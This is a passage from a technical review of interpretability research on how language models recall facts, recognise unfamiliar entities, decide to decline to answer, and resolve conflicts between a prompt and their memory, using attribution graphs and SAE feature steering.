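Steering gives better evidence that these groups matter. Suppressing the middle-step group lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling its activation raised it. This also held for questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. It had apparently recalled the right state or country in those cases, but either represented it too weakly or failed to get from it to the capital.

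Questions about capitals may be especially favourable for finding an intermediate step, since Templeton and colleagues found none among the most important features on some other prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Which features carry over from Dallas to Oakland

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) compares the Dallas and Oakland graphs feature by feature, using a CLT for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The method starts with the most influential features in a graph. A language model proposes concepts that might be relevant and writes short probe prompts about them, for example by replacing the capital of Texas with the capital of California. Fixed rules then classify each feature by the tokens on which it is most active across the probes.

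A feature that peaks on "Texas" in every probe is classified as a detector for that word. A feature that peaks on words such as "is", just before a meaningful word, is classified as promoting the word that follows. For instance, a feature in layer 20 was most active immediately before "capital", so its label under these rules is "say capital". Features that are active across a whole phrase are classified as relation features.

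Of 39 features in the Dallas graph, 25 (64%) carried over to the Oakland prompt, and their mean layer was 6.3. The other 14 had a mean layer of 16.4 and mostly promoted specific words, such as "Austin" or "Texas". Birardi concludes that early layers provide a general structure for the task and late layers specialise in particular answers.

The evidence for this is thin. The two prompts share nearly all their words, so features for "capital" and "containing" are bound to be active on both. As expected, the groups for Dallas and Texas did not carry over, so the 64% is little evidence of how the model gets from a city to its state. The rules also let a feature count as promoting a word only from layer 7 onwards, so part of the contrast between early and late layers comes from how the categories are defined. The most serious weakness is that the validation is correlational. It compares when features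 are active on one pair of prompts, without changing any of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping fifty states

Birardi later revised the paper under the title *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* and added such interventions. The revised study covers questions of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" for all 50 states, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, the method swaps one state's features for the other's and counts a success if the new capital appears anywhere in the continuation. It can change the features for the city, the state and the capital separately or together. Three smaller sets of questions have the same structure:

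- books, where the model has to get from a character to the book and then to its author
- products, where it goes from a product to the company and then to the founder
- paintings, where it goes from a painting to the painter and then to the painter's first name

The table gives the percentage of successful swaps at a fixed strength.

| Questions | Pairs | First entity only | Middle step only | Answer only | Middle step and answer |
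|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 43.6 |
| Books | 90 | 8.9 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 66.7 |
| Products | 132 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 34.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Changing only the middle step comes closest to the California experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It succeeded for about a quarter of the state pairs and nearly two thirds of the book pairs. The books are the strongest evidence for a usable middle step, because changing only the author features was far less effective. For paintings, the test barely separates the last two steps, because the painter's name contains the first name.

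Changing both the middle step and the answer worked better for capitals, but features for the new capital can promote its name directly, so those successes don't require a lookup from state to capital. The same applies to the study's highest success rate for capitals, 72.8% of state swaps, which Birardi reached by choosing the best combination of groups for each pair and searching for a suitable strength. Random features succeeded in 0.7% of swaps. The difference is good evidence that the labels identify relevant features, but it doesn't mean that Gemma uses a two-step chain for 72.8% of pairs.

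The low success rate for cities is more puzzling. If the model goes from city to state to capital, replacing the features for Dallas with those for Oakland should also change the later steps, yet such swaps worked in only 8.3% of cases. Adding city features to a swap of state and capital features reduced its success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. Birardi attributes this to city features representing what the model reads, while state and capital features represent what it should produce. If the labelled features capture mainly the city's name, amplifying them may not trigger the lookup of its state.

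A further experiment kept Dallas as the target and tested whether the answers for the other 49 states could be changed to "Austin". The automatically grouped features succeeded for 40 states. The 22 features that a person had selected in Neuronpedia's Dallas graph succeeded for 38, with an average of only four features amplified at a time. The 100 most influential features in the graph, used without labels, succeeded for 6. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the labelled sets allowed several combinations of groups to be tried and the unlabelled set allowed only one. But when Birardi shuffled the labels on the 22 hand-picked features, which left just as many combinations to try, they failed for every state.

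Some failed swaps changed the state but did not produce its capital. When Birardi suppressed Vermont's features and amplified those for Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features labelled "Kansas" may represent places in Kansas in general. If so, the model also needs the prompt's request for a capital to select Topeka, and strong steering can override that request. Other failures depended more clearly on steering strength. With Arkansas as the target and Indiana as the source, amplifying the features by a factor of 20 produced a meaningless word, while a factor of 5 produced "Little Rock".

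## How models register whether they know an entity

The prompts about Michael Jordan and Dallas concern entities the model can recall facts about. If the name is unknown, the MLP layers have no fact to supply, but the model must still produce a next token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues plain text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks the same question in a chat, it apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him. The MLP account explains how an attribute reaches the answer, but not how a model detects that it has no attribute to retrieve.

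### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that marks whether the model knows an entity. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted the base models, which have had no chat training, for attributes such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are approximate, because a model can guess a song's genre correctly, or fail on the tested attributes while knowing others.

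They then used published SAEs to record which features were active on the last token of each name. Each feature $j$ received a separation score,

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which it was active. A score of 1 would mean that the feature was active on every known entity and on no unknown one. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities.

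The team wanted features that work for any kind of entity, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best known-entity feature, in layer 13, is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-entity feature, in layer 15, is active on "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men". In Llama 3.1 8B, the best features of this kind are also in the middle layers.

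Familiar names tend to consist of predictable sequences of tokens, so the features might only track how predictable a token is. On ordinary web text, however, the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability was at most 0.067 in any of the three models. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
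|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed almost half of the new songs. Some of the song titles may have been phrases that already occurred in the training data.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of each model. They added a feature's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream vector, to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown entities, amplifying the unknown-entity feature raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball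 player.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have built refusal on a signal that already existed. Editing Gemma 2 2B's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction made refusals much rarer. Steering and weight editing had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The evidence that the known-entity feature causes invented answers is weaker. Amplifying it made Gemma 2 2B invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declines to answer questions about, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did not reduce them. Refusal also does not rise steadily with the strength of steering on the unknown-entity feature. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know, was born. It declined when Ferrando and colleagues amplified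 the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 200, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

When asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known entities, and amplifying the known-entity feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. The features therefore somewhat influence the model's reports about its own knowledge, but those reports are unreliable even when neither feature is amplified.

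### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The features also affect the attention heads that retrieve attributes. One head in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers" when the entity is the player Kawhi Leonard. This head and another in layer 18 attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to known names, while amplifying the known-entity feature increased their attention to unknown names.

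Steering can have this effect because an attention head computes a key vector from the residual stream at each earlier token and compares it with a query vector $q$ at the current token. If $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys, then, leaving normalization aside, adding $\alpha d$ at the name changes the head's score for that token by

$$\alpha\; q \cdot (W_K\, d)$$

before the scores become attention weights. A feature can therefore increase attention to a name without containing any information about the person's sport. Attribution graphs would miss this effect because they freeze the attention patterns.

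Strong steering in almost any direction might disturb attention, so Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change across later heads with the change from ten random SAE features. The table counts the comparisons in which the familiarity feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
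|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B passed 9 of the 10 comparisons, so the poor result in the table may be due more to the choice of feature than to the model. If the effect also occurs without steering, how strongly heads read from the subject would depend partly on whether the model recognises it, which would refine the extraction claim.

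### "Can't answer" as the default

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas prompt also built attribution graphs of how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to the question about Michael Batkin. Features related to sport promote naming a sport, as they do for Michael Jordan, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default in a chat.

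A group of "unknown name" features also pushes the model toward declining to answer. These features get input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names, so they too seem to be active unless something suppresses them. In the graph for Michael Jordan, features for the player activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

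A simplified sum illustrates the circuit. Let $b$ be the input to the "can't answer" group from the chat format, $u$ the input from "unknown name" features and $k$ the suppression by the "known" features. The group is active if

$$h = b + u - k > 0$$

In an invented example, Batkin has $b = 2$, $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, which gives 3, and the model declines to answer. Jordan has $b = 2$, $u = 0$ and $k = 4$, which gives −2, and the model answers. The sum does not measure whether the model has retrieved the right sport.

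Steering experiments supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit the researchers identified is probably incomplete.

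### A familiar name with no stored answer

If recognising a name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer, the model should sometimes answer when it knows the person but not the fact. The Anthropic team found such a case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

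Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. In the simplified sum, $b = 2$, $u = 0.5$ and $k = 3$ would give −0.5, just enough to switch off the "can't answer" group. The model then has to output a title, and the association between Karpathy and deep learning is enough to make a famous deep learning paper a plausible answer. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active, and activating them made the model make up an answer.

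This error shows a weakness in the circuit, because a "known answer" feature that responds to a famous name can be active even when the model has no answer to the particular question. It is only one natural error in one model, so it does not show how many invented answers arise this way.

A signal computed after the whole question could avoid this mistake. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in chat models by comparing feature activity just before correct and incorrect answers, excluding questions that the model declined. In Gemma 2B IT, an older and smaller chat model, they found a feature that is otherwise active on text such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". It distinguished wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a higher activation than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with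 50% by chance. The model therefore represented some uncertainty before answering.

A model can also decline to answer a question when it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to play a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, it replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instructions, it answered correctly. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing a child increased the activity of "I don't know" features.

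A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed to the refusal. The feature was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so it did not cause the refusal by itself. The example concerns arithmetic and a single graph, but it shows that a model can decline a question it is able to answer.

### Swapping familiarity between questions

Most of this evidence comes from strong steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Ferrando and colleagues' features also affect answers at their normal activations. They first repeated the steering experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33.0% to 79.0%. The share rose for all four entity types.

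The figure depends on the scoring method. Ferrando and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases, and that method gives 92.3% for the same steered replies. Che and Li used a language model to judge whether a reply contained a substantive answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a separate set of 574 replies.

They then paired 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. Without intervention, Gemma declined 30.4% of the first group and 58.1% of the second, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. They then used an interchange intervention, which copied a feature's activation at the last token of the name from one question in a pair to the other, in both directions. If the feature is what makes the model decline, copying its activation in either direction should close most of the gap.

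| What the researchers swapped | Share of the difference reproduced on known entities | Share removed on unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features differs clearly from zero. The sample is small, though, and the 95% intervals extend to between 24% and 39%, so the features could have a moderate effect that the test missed.

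The average-difference direction is the average residual stream for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. It uses no SAE, and it can include anything that separates the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping it raised the share of questions about known entities that the model declined from 30% to 70%, close to the 74.8% for unknown entities. This is good evidence that information at the name can make the model decline without unnaturally strong steering. However, removing the direction from questions about unknown entities had little effect, so other parts of the model probably carry the same information.

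As a check on the method, Che and Li applied it to 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model. Swapping these features transferred about 95% of the difference between singular and plural sentences, so the test can detect features that matter. However, this was a somewhat easier case, because the sentences differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, while two entities in a pair differ in many ways.

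Copying the known-entity feature also failed to improve recall. Che and Li asked Gemma 500 questions twice, once with an entity's common name and once with a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game Battlefield Play4Free. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The residual stream at the name therefore contains information that helps Gemma find the answer, but the known-entity feature doesn't carry it.

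### Why the two tests disagree

The steering experiment changes the feature far more than a swap does. The direction for the unknown-entity feature is not the same in the encoder and the decoder, and adding one unit along the decoder direction raises the feature's input by about 0.28. Steering at a strength of 400 therefore adds

$$400 \times 0.2825 = 113$$

to the feature. Its median at the name is 4.8 and the largest value on 400 questions was 31.7, so steering takes it to about 118. In the matched pairs, the average difference between unknown and known entities was only 4.6. Steering thus changes the feature about 25 times as much as the typical swap.

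A toy model shows how this can produce opposite results. The model declines to answer when its score, the sum of other signals and 0.1 times the feature's activation, exceeds 10.

| Question | Other signals | Feature | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known entity | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | answers |
| Unknown entity | 11 | 7 | 11.7 | declines |
| Known entity, feature from the unknown one | 4 | 7 | 4.7 | answers |
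| Unknown entity, feature from the known one | 11 | 2 | 11.2 | declines |
| Known entity, steered by 113 | 4 | 115 | 15.5 | declines |

The feature accounts for 0.5 of the 7.5 points that separate the two questions, or about 7%. Strongly steering the feature can still be enough by itself to make the model decline. Che and Li point out that in a real model, strong steering could also trigger later computations that the feature never affects at normal values.

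One experiment tested the effect of strength directly by changing the feature only at the last token of the name. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, Gemma declined 37.0% with the feature unchanged. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its normal range, raised this to 38.5%, and setting it to 117.8, the value that steering reaches, raised it to 49.0%. These increases are roughly 0.14 and 0.11 percentage points per unit above the feature's median. The results are consistent with a weak effect at all strengths and do not by themselves require a special mechanism beyond the normal range.

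At the same extreme value, changing only the name's last token added 12 points, while the original steering, which also changed every later token in the prompt, added 46. Most of the original effect therefore seems to depend on the later tokens. The swap did not change those tokens, so it may have missed a role that the same direction plays there. This would help explain why removing the direction from all of the model's weights had such a large effect on refusals.

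Che and Li cite two other 2026 checks that also distinguish detection from control. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that steers refusal. In a replication on a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering single features did not improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), while removing several at once increased hallucination.

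### Facts that fine-tuning puts out of reach

A model that gives a wrong answer about a known entity may still have the fact in its weights. To study the effects of teaching a model new facts, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven equal-sized sets of questions, in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. More unknown facts led to more wrong answers on other questions, especially after longer training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of questions correctly after training only on facts it already knew, but 17.8% after training only on unknown ones.

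To find features associated with this decline, the researchers used existing SAEs for the middle layer of each model. They looked for features whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts, and kept those that did so in all 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. They then steered these features one at a time in the models trained only on unknown facts.

The most effective change in Llama raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, which closes about 39% of the gap. Steering features whose activity had not changed with the training mixture mostly made answers worse. In the three models, 72% to 87% of the recovered facts were ones that the model trained on known facts could also answer. Much of the lost knowledge must still have been in the weights, since steering one feature can hardly supply the missing answers to so many questions. So a model's failure to recall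 a fact is weak evidence that a layer doesn't store it.

The results do not show that the features caused the forgetting. The feature behind Llama's largest gain had become less active as the share of unknown facts grew, yet the answers improved when researchers suppressed it further. The best interventions also pushed features well past their activity levels in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct for such imprecise changes, and do not claim that steering restores the earlier mechanism.

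These are not familiarity features either. The largest gains were mostly on questions about countries and capitals, and two of the best Llama features respond to places. The models had also not been trained to decline questions, so the experiment tests access to facts rather than the decision to answer.

### Is recognition separate from retrieval?

Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known only if the model could retrieve facts about it. This makes it hard to tell whether a feature that separates known from unknown entities detects a familiar name or measures how much the MLP layers have already written about the entity. Nanda and colleagues' work on Pythia-2.8b makes the second explanation plausible, since known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1. Recognition might then be a by-product of enrichment rather than the result of a separate lookup.

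A model can recognize an entity without retrieving the correct fact about it. In the Karpathy example, features that indicate knowledge were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku although the model could not name a correct paper. In Che and Li's experiment with rare names, copying the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B did not transfer the answer. Recognition therefore seems neither to be sufficient for retrieval nor to carry the attribute, though the evidence comes from one example and one feature.

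A more decisive experiment would compare two questions about the same familiar entity, one that the model can answer and one that it cannot. If the name comes before the question, a recognition feature at the name should have the same activation in both cases. Any difference between the replies would then have to come from later tokens, where a signal that the answer is missing could still change the model's decision to answer.

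The MLP account has no step for deciding whether to answer, and the evidence supports adding one. This step uses information available at the subject, but it affects refusal more clearly than it affects which fact the model retrieves. If it also influences attention, as proposed, it would be more closely tied to extraction, but the evidence for that causal effect comes from steering. No one has yet shown that a familiarity feature normally differs enough between known and unknown entities to change what the attention heads retrieve.

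## When the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized

If a prompt reads "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", a language model can copy "London" from the passage or recall "Paris" from memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Two processes that normally lead to the same answer now lead to different ones. One is retrieval, which the MLP account places in MLP layers at "France". The other is copying, in which attention heads move a word from the passage to the end of the prompt.

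A feature that responds to such a prompt could signal that the passage and memory conflict, which of them will determine the answer, or what the answer will be. An interchange intervention could in principle distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model answers "Paris" on the France prompt, but "Madrid" on a similar prompt whose passage gives Madrid as the capital of Italy. The table shows the expected result of copying each kind of signal from the France prompt to the Italy prompt.

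| Signal copied | Meaning on the France prompt | Expected answer on the Italy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The passage and memory disagree | "Madrid", because both prompts contain a conflict |
| Source | The answer comes from memory | "Rome" |
| Answer | The answer is "Paris" | "Paris" |

### Finding and editing features with SpARE

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, first looked for signs of the conflict in the activations of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each model questions with a passage that either agreed with its memory or contradicted it, then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifiers improved up to the middle layers and then got worse, especially those trained on MLP or attention outputs.

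This shows that the middle layers contain information about the conflict, but not that the model uses it. In NQSwap, one of the team's two datasets, the conflicting passages are ordinary passages with the right answer replaced by another name, so the classifiers may partly have detected that the edited text was odd. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports another sign of conflict in the last hidden states, which concentrate on slightly fewer dimensions when the passage contradicts memory.

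To find the source signal, Zhao and colleagues used only prompts with a conflict and sorted them by whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. They encoded the residual stream at the last token with an SAE and calculated the mutual information between each feature's activation $Z_i$ and the source of the answer $Y$:

$$I(Z_i; Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} P(z, y)\, \log \frac{P(z, y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

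This is zero if the activation carries no information about which source the model used. The team kept the highest-ranked features in each layer. They labeled those that were more active when the model used the passage as context features, and the others as memory features. For Gemma 2 9B, this left about 400 features across six layers, or roughly 0.05% of the total.

The two groups of prompts contain different questions, which is a weakness. A model probably answers from memory more often when it has memorized a fact well, so a "memory" feature could reflect how well the model has memorized the fact rather than which source it will use.

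The team's method, SpARE, then edits the residual stream at the last token. To steer toward memory, it reduces the context features and raises the memory features:

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\ \bar z_i^{\,C}) \qquad z_i^+ = \max(\bar z_i^{\,M} - z_i,\ 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \Big( \sum_{i \in M} z_i^+ d_i - \sum_{i \in C} z_i^- d_i \Big)$$

Here $\bar z_i^{\,C}$ and $\bar z_i^{\,M}$ are the feature's average activations when the model used the passage and when it used memory. Suppose a context feature has an activation of 2 and an average of 3, while a memory feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4. SpARE subtracts 2 from the first and adds 3 to the second, then multiplies both changes by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the team's setting for Llama 3 8B, the changes become −4 and +6. The features end at −2 and 7, past the limits of 0 and 4 that the formula was meant to enforce.

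Zhao and colleagues measured how often the model gave exactly the expected answer. Their baselines included prompts with worked examples of the desired choice, and contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage. Two other baselines edited the residual stream with averages from the two groups, without using an SAE. The table shows the best baseline in each case.

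| Model and dataset | Memory: no steering (%) | Memory: best baseline (%) | Memory: SpARE (%) | Passage: no steering (%) | Passage: best baseline (%) | Passage: SpARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQSwap | 26.6 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, NQSwap | 22.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQSwap | 26.3 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 19.0 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 69.4 | 88.5 | 92.2 |
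| Llama 2 7B, Macnoise | 22.4 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 17.1 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 88.0 |

SpARE did best in all twelve comparisons, but its lead was under 5 points in nine of them. The same features worked on many questions with different answers, so they probably represent which source the model uses, memory or the passage, rather than a particular answer. Steering toward memory was harder than steering toward the passage and never produced the memorised answer in more than half of cases.

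Both halves of the edit were necessary. When only the unwanted source's features were removed, the model gave neither answer on any question. Adding only the desired source's features gave worse results than no steering. This suggests that the context features don't simply suppress a finished answer from memory, since removing them should then have produced that answer.

*MemToC* (2026) describes a similar failure when a software tool that the model has called returns false information. Steering toward memory with the SpARE recipe never raised the share of memorised answers by more than 5 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the model followed the tool up to 35 points less often but usually gave neither the tool's answer nor the memorised one.

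### Eight features instead of four hundred

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, suspected that most of SpARE's features were unnecessary. They steered context features in Gemma 2 9B one at a time and found that some worked better alone than all the context features in the same layer did together. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked fairly low on mutual information. A feature that reliably indicates whether the model is drawing on the prompt or its memory may therefore have little effect on which one it uses. Arad and colleagues similarly found that what activates a feature can differ from how it affects the output.

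Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), looks for features that many others activate:

1. Take the ten context features with the highest mutual information in each of a range of layers.
2. Steer each one separately on ten questions. In that layer and every later one, record the five features whose activation rises most.
3. Draw an edge from the steered feature to each of those five, and rank the features by their number of incoming edges.
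4. Test the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer of the most effective one becomes the key layer, unless a feature in an earlier layer works better.
5. Steer the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it.

This left between 8 and 15 features per model. For Gemma 2 9B on Macnoise, there were eight, in layers 24 to 28.

Zhang and colleagues steered the model only toward the passage. They tested questions that the model had answered from memory instead of the passage, and counted a success if it switched to the passage's answer. They also checked for side effects on questions where the passage was correct and the model had already answered correctly.

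| Model and dataset | Switched to the passage: SpARE (%) | Switched to the passage: KPI (%) | Still correct without a conflict: SpARE (%) | Still correct without a conflict: KPI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQSwap | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQSwap | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQSwap | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
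| Llama 3.1 8B, Macnoise | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

The average success rate rose from 56.7% to 66.8%. The paper's figure of an 18% improvement is relative to SpARE's rate. More than half of the gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, and the average gain in the other five rows is 5.6 percentage points.

The comparison also changes both the number of features and the layers edited. SpARE edited layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma. Three of KPI's eight features for Macnoise are in layers 24 and 25, and all three also appear in SpARE's published list of context features. The other five are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE did not edit. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute SpARE's low score on Macnoise to a poor choice of layers, so KPI's advantage there may have little to do with using fewer features.

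The reduction in side effects is more convincing. KPI also did better than SpARE on FaithEval, a set of questions with more elaborate invented passages. Neither method had used FaithEval to select features. KPI raised accuracy from around 50% to around 60% in all three models, while SpARE lowered it in five of six settings, once to 11.1%.

In the KPI study, Zhang and colleagues also steered features to see how they work. Steering the key feature in layer 28 of Gemma made most attention heads in the next key layer attend more to the answer in the passage. Steering a strong feature in layer 24 had the same effect in that same layer, but it made many heads in layer 25 attend less to the answer. They conclude that early features like this one act by activating later ones.

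The "path" may be simpler than that suggests, because some of the edges in KPI's graph could connect copies of one signal, like the repeated Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found with per-layer transcoders. Features in neighbouring layers have decoder directions similar to the key feature's, and adding the key feature's own direction a few layers early worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. If a feature in layer 26 and one in layer 27 have nearly the same direction, steering the first will increase the second's activation through the residual stream, even if no layer computes anything in between.

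### A single direction in layer 16

Finding the source signal may not require an SAE. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on passages that contradict what it had memorized, with an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. Each passage and question appeared with both instructions, which avoids the weakness in SpARE's selection that the two groups of prompts could differ in how well the model knows the fact.

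To find the relevant layers, Minder and colleagues copied attention outputs at the last token from one prompt to another. When the prompts differed only in the instruction, copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between "London" and "Paris". Yet "London" remained unlikely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source before the answer appears. They then used pairs of prompts with the same instruction but different answers. The memorised answer and the passage's answer depended on partly different layers, but neither transferred well without layer 24. This is good evidence that the source signal and the answer signal are separate.

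They next searched for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that represents the choice between the passage and memory. They used the same kind of trained swap as DAS, but limited it to one dimension and adjusted the direction until the swap made the model follow the other prompt's instruction. They could then delete the instruction from the prompt and control which source the model used by setting the component along this direction to 6 for the passage or −6 for memory.

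Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with steering, compared with 95% with the instruction instead. Steering along the same direction scored 73% in the original chat model, which had never been trained on the task, well above that model's score with instructions. It also worked in the base model when the prompt contained ten worked examples, but scored 0% without them. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

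Steering toward the passage worked best when the model could copy the answer from it. It was less reliable when the passage changed only one step of a calculation, for example by stating that 5 + 1 = 8 when the question asked for (5 + 1)/2. The direction may therefore control copying more than it controls whether the model treats the passage as true.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

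Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, intervened earlier in the process, at the false answer in the passage. They wrote pairs of sentences that mention the same false answer. In one pair about Elkhorn Ridge, a landform in Antarctica, the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas in connection with gardening. They averaged the residual stream at the false answer over thousands of such sentences and took the difference:

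$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ at the false answer should make the model ignore that answer, and a negative multiple should make it copy the answer. The team tested this on two question sets with Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 1B and T5Gemma 2B, which has a separate encoder for the prompt.

Steering toward recall with a multiple of 30, with the question placed before the passage, raised Gemma's rate of memorised answers on the PopQA dataset from near zero to 66%. The rate reached about 74% for T5Gemma and only 25% for OLMo. Steering toward copying needed a multiple of only −3. It also worked at the subject and at the last token, while steering toward recall worked only at the false answer and made the model's text much less fluent.

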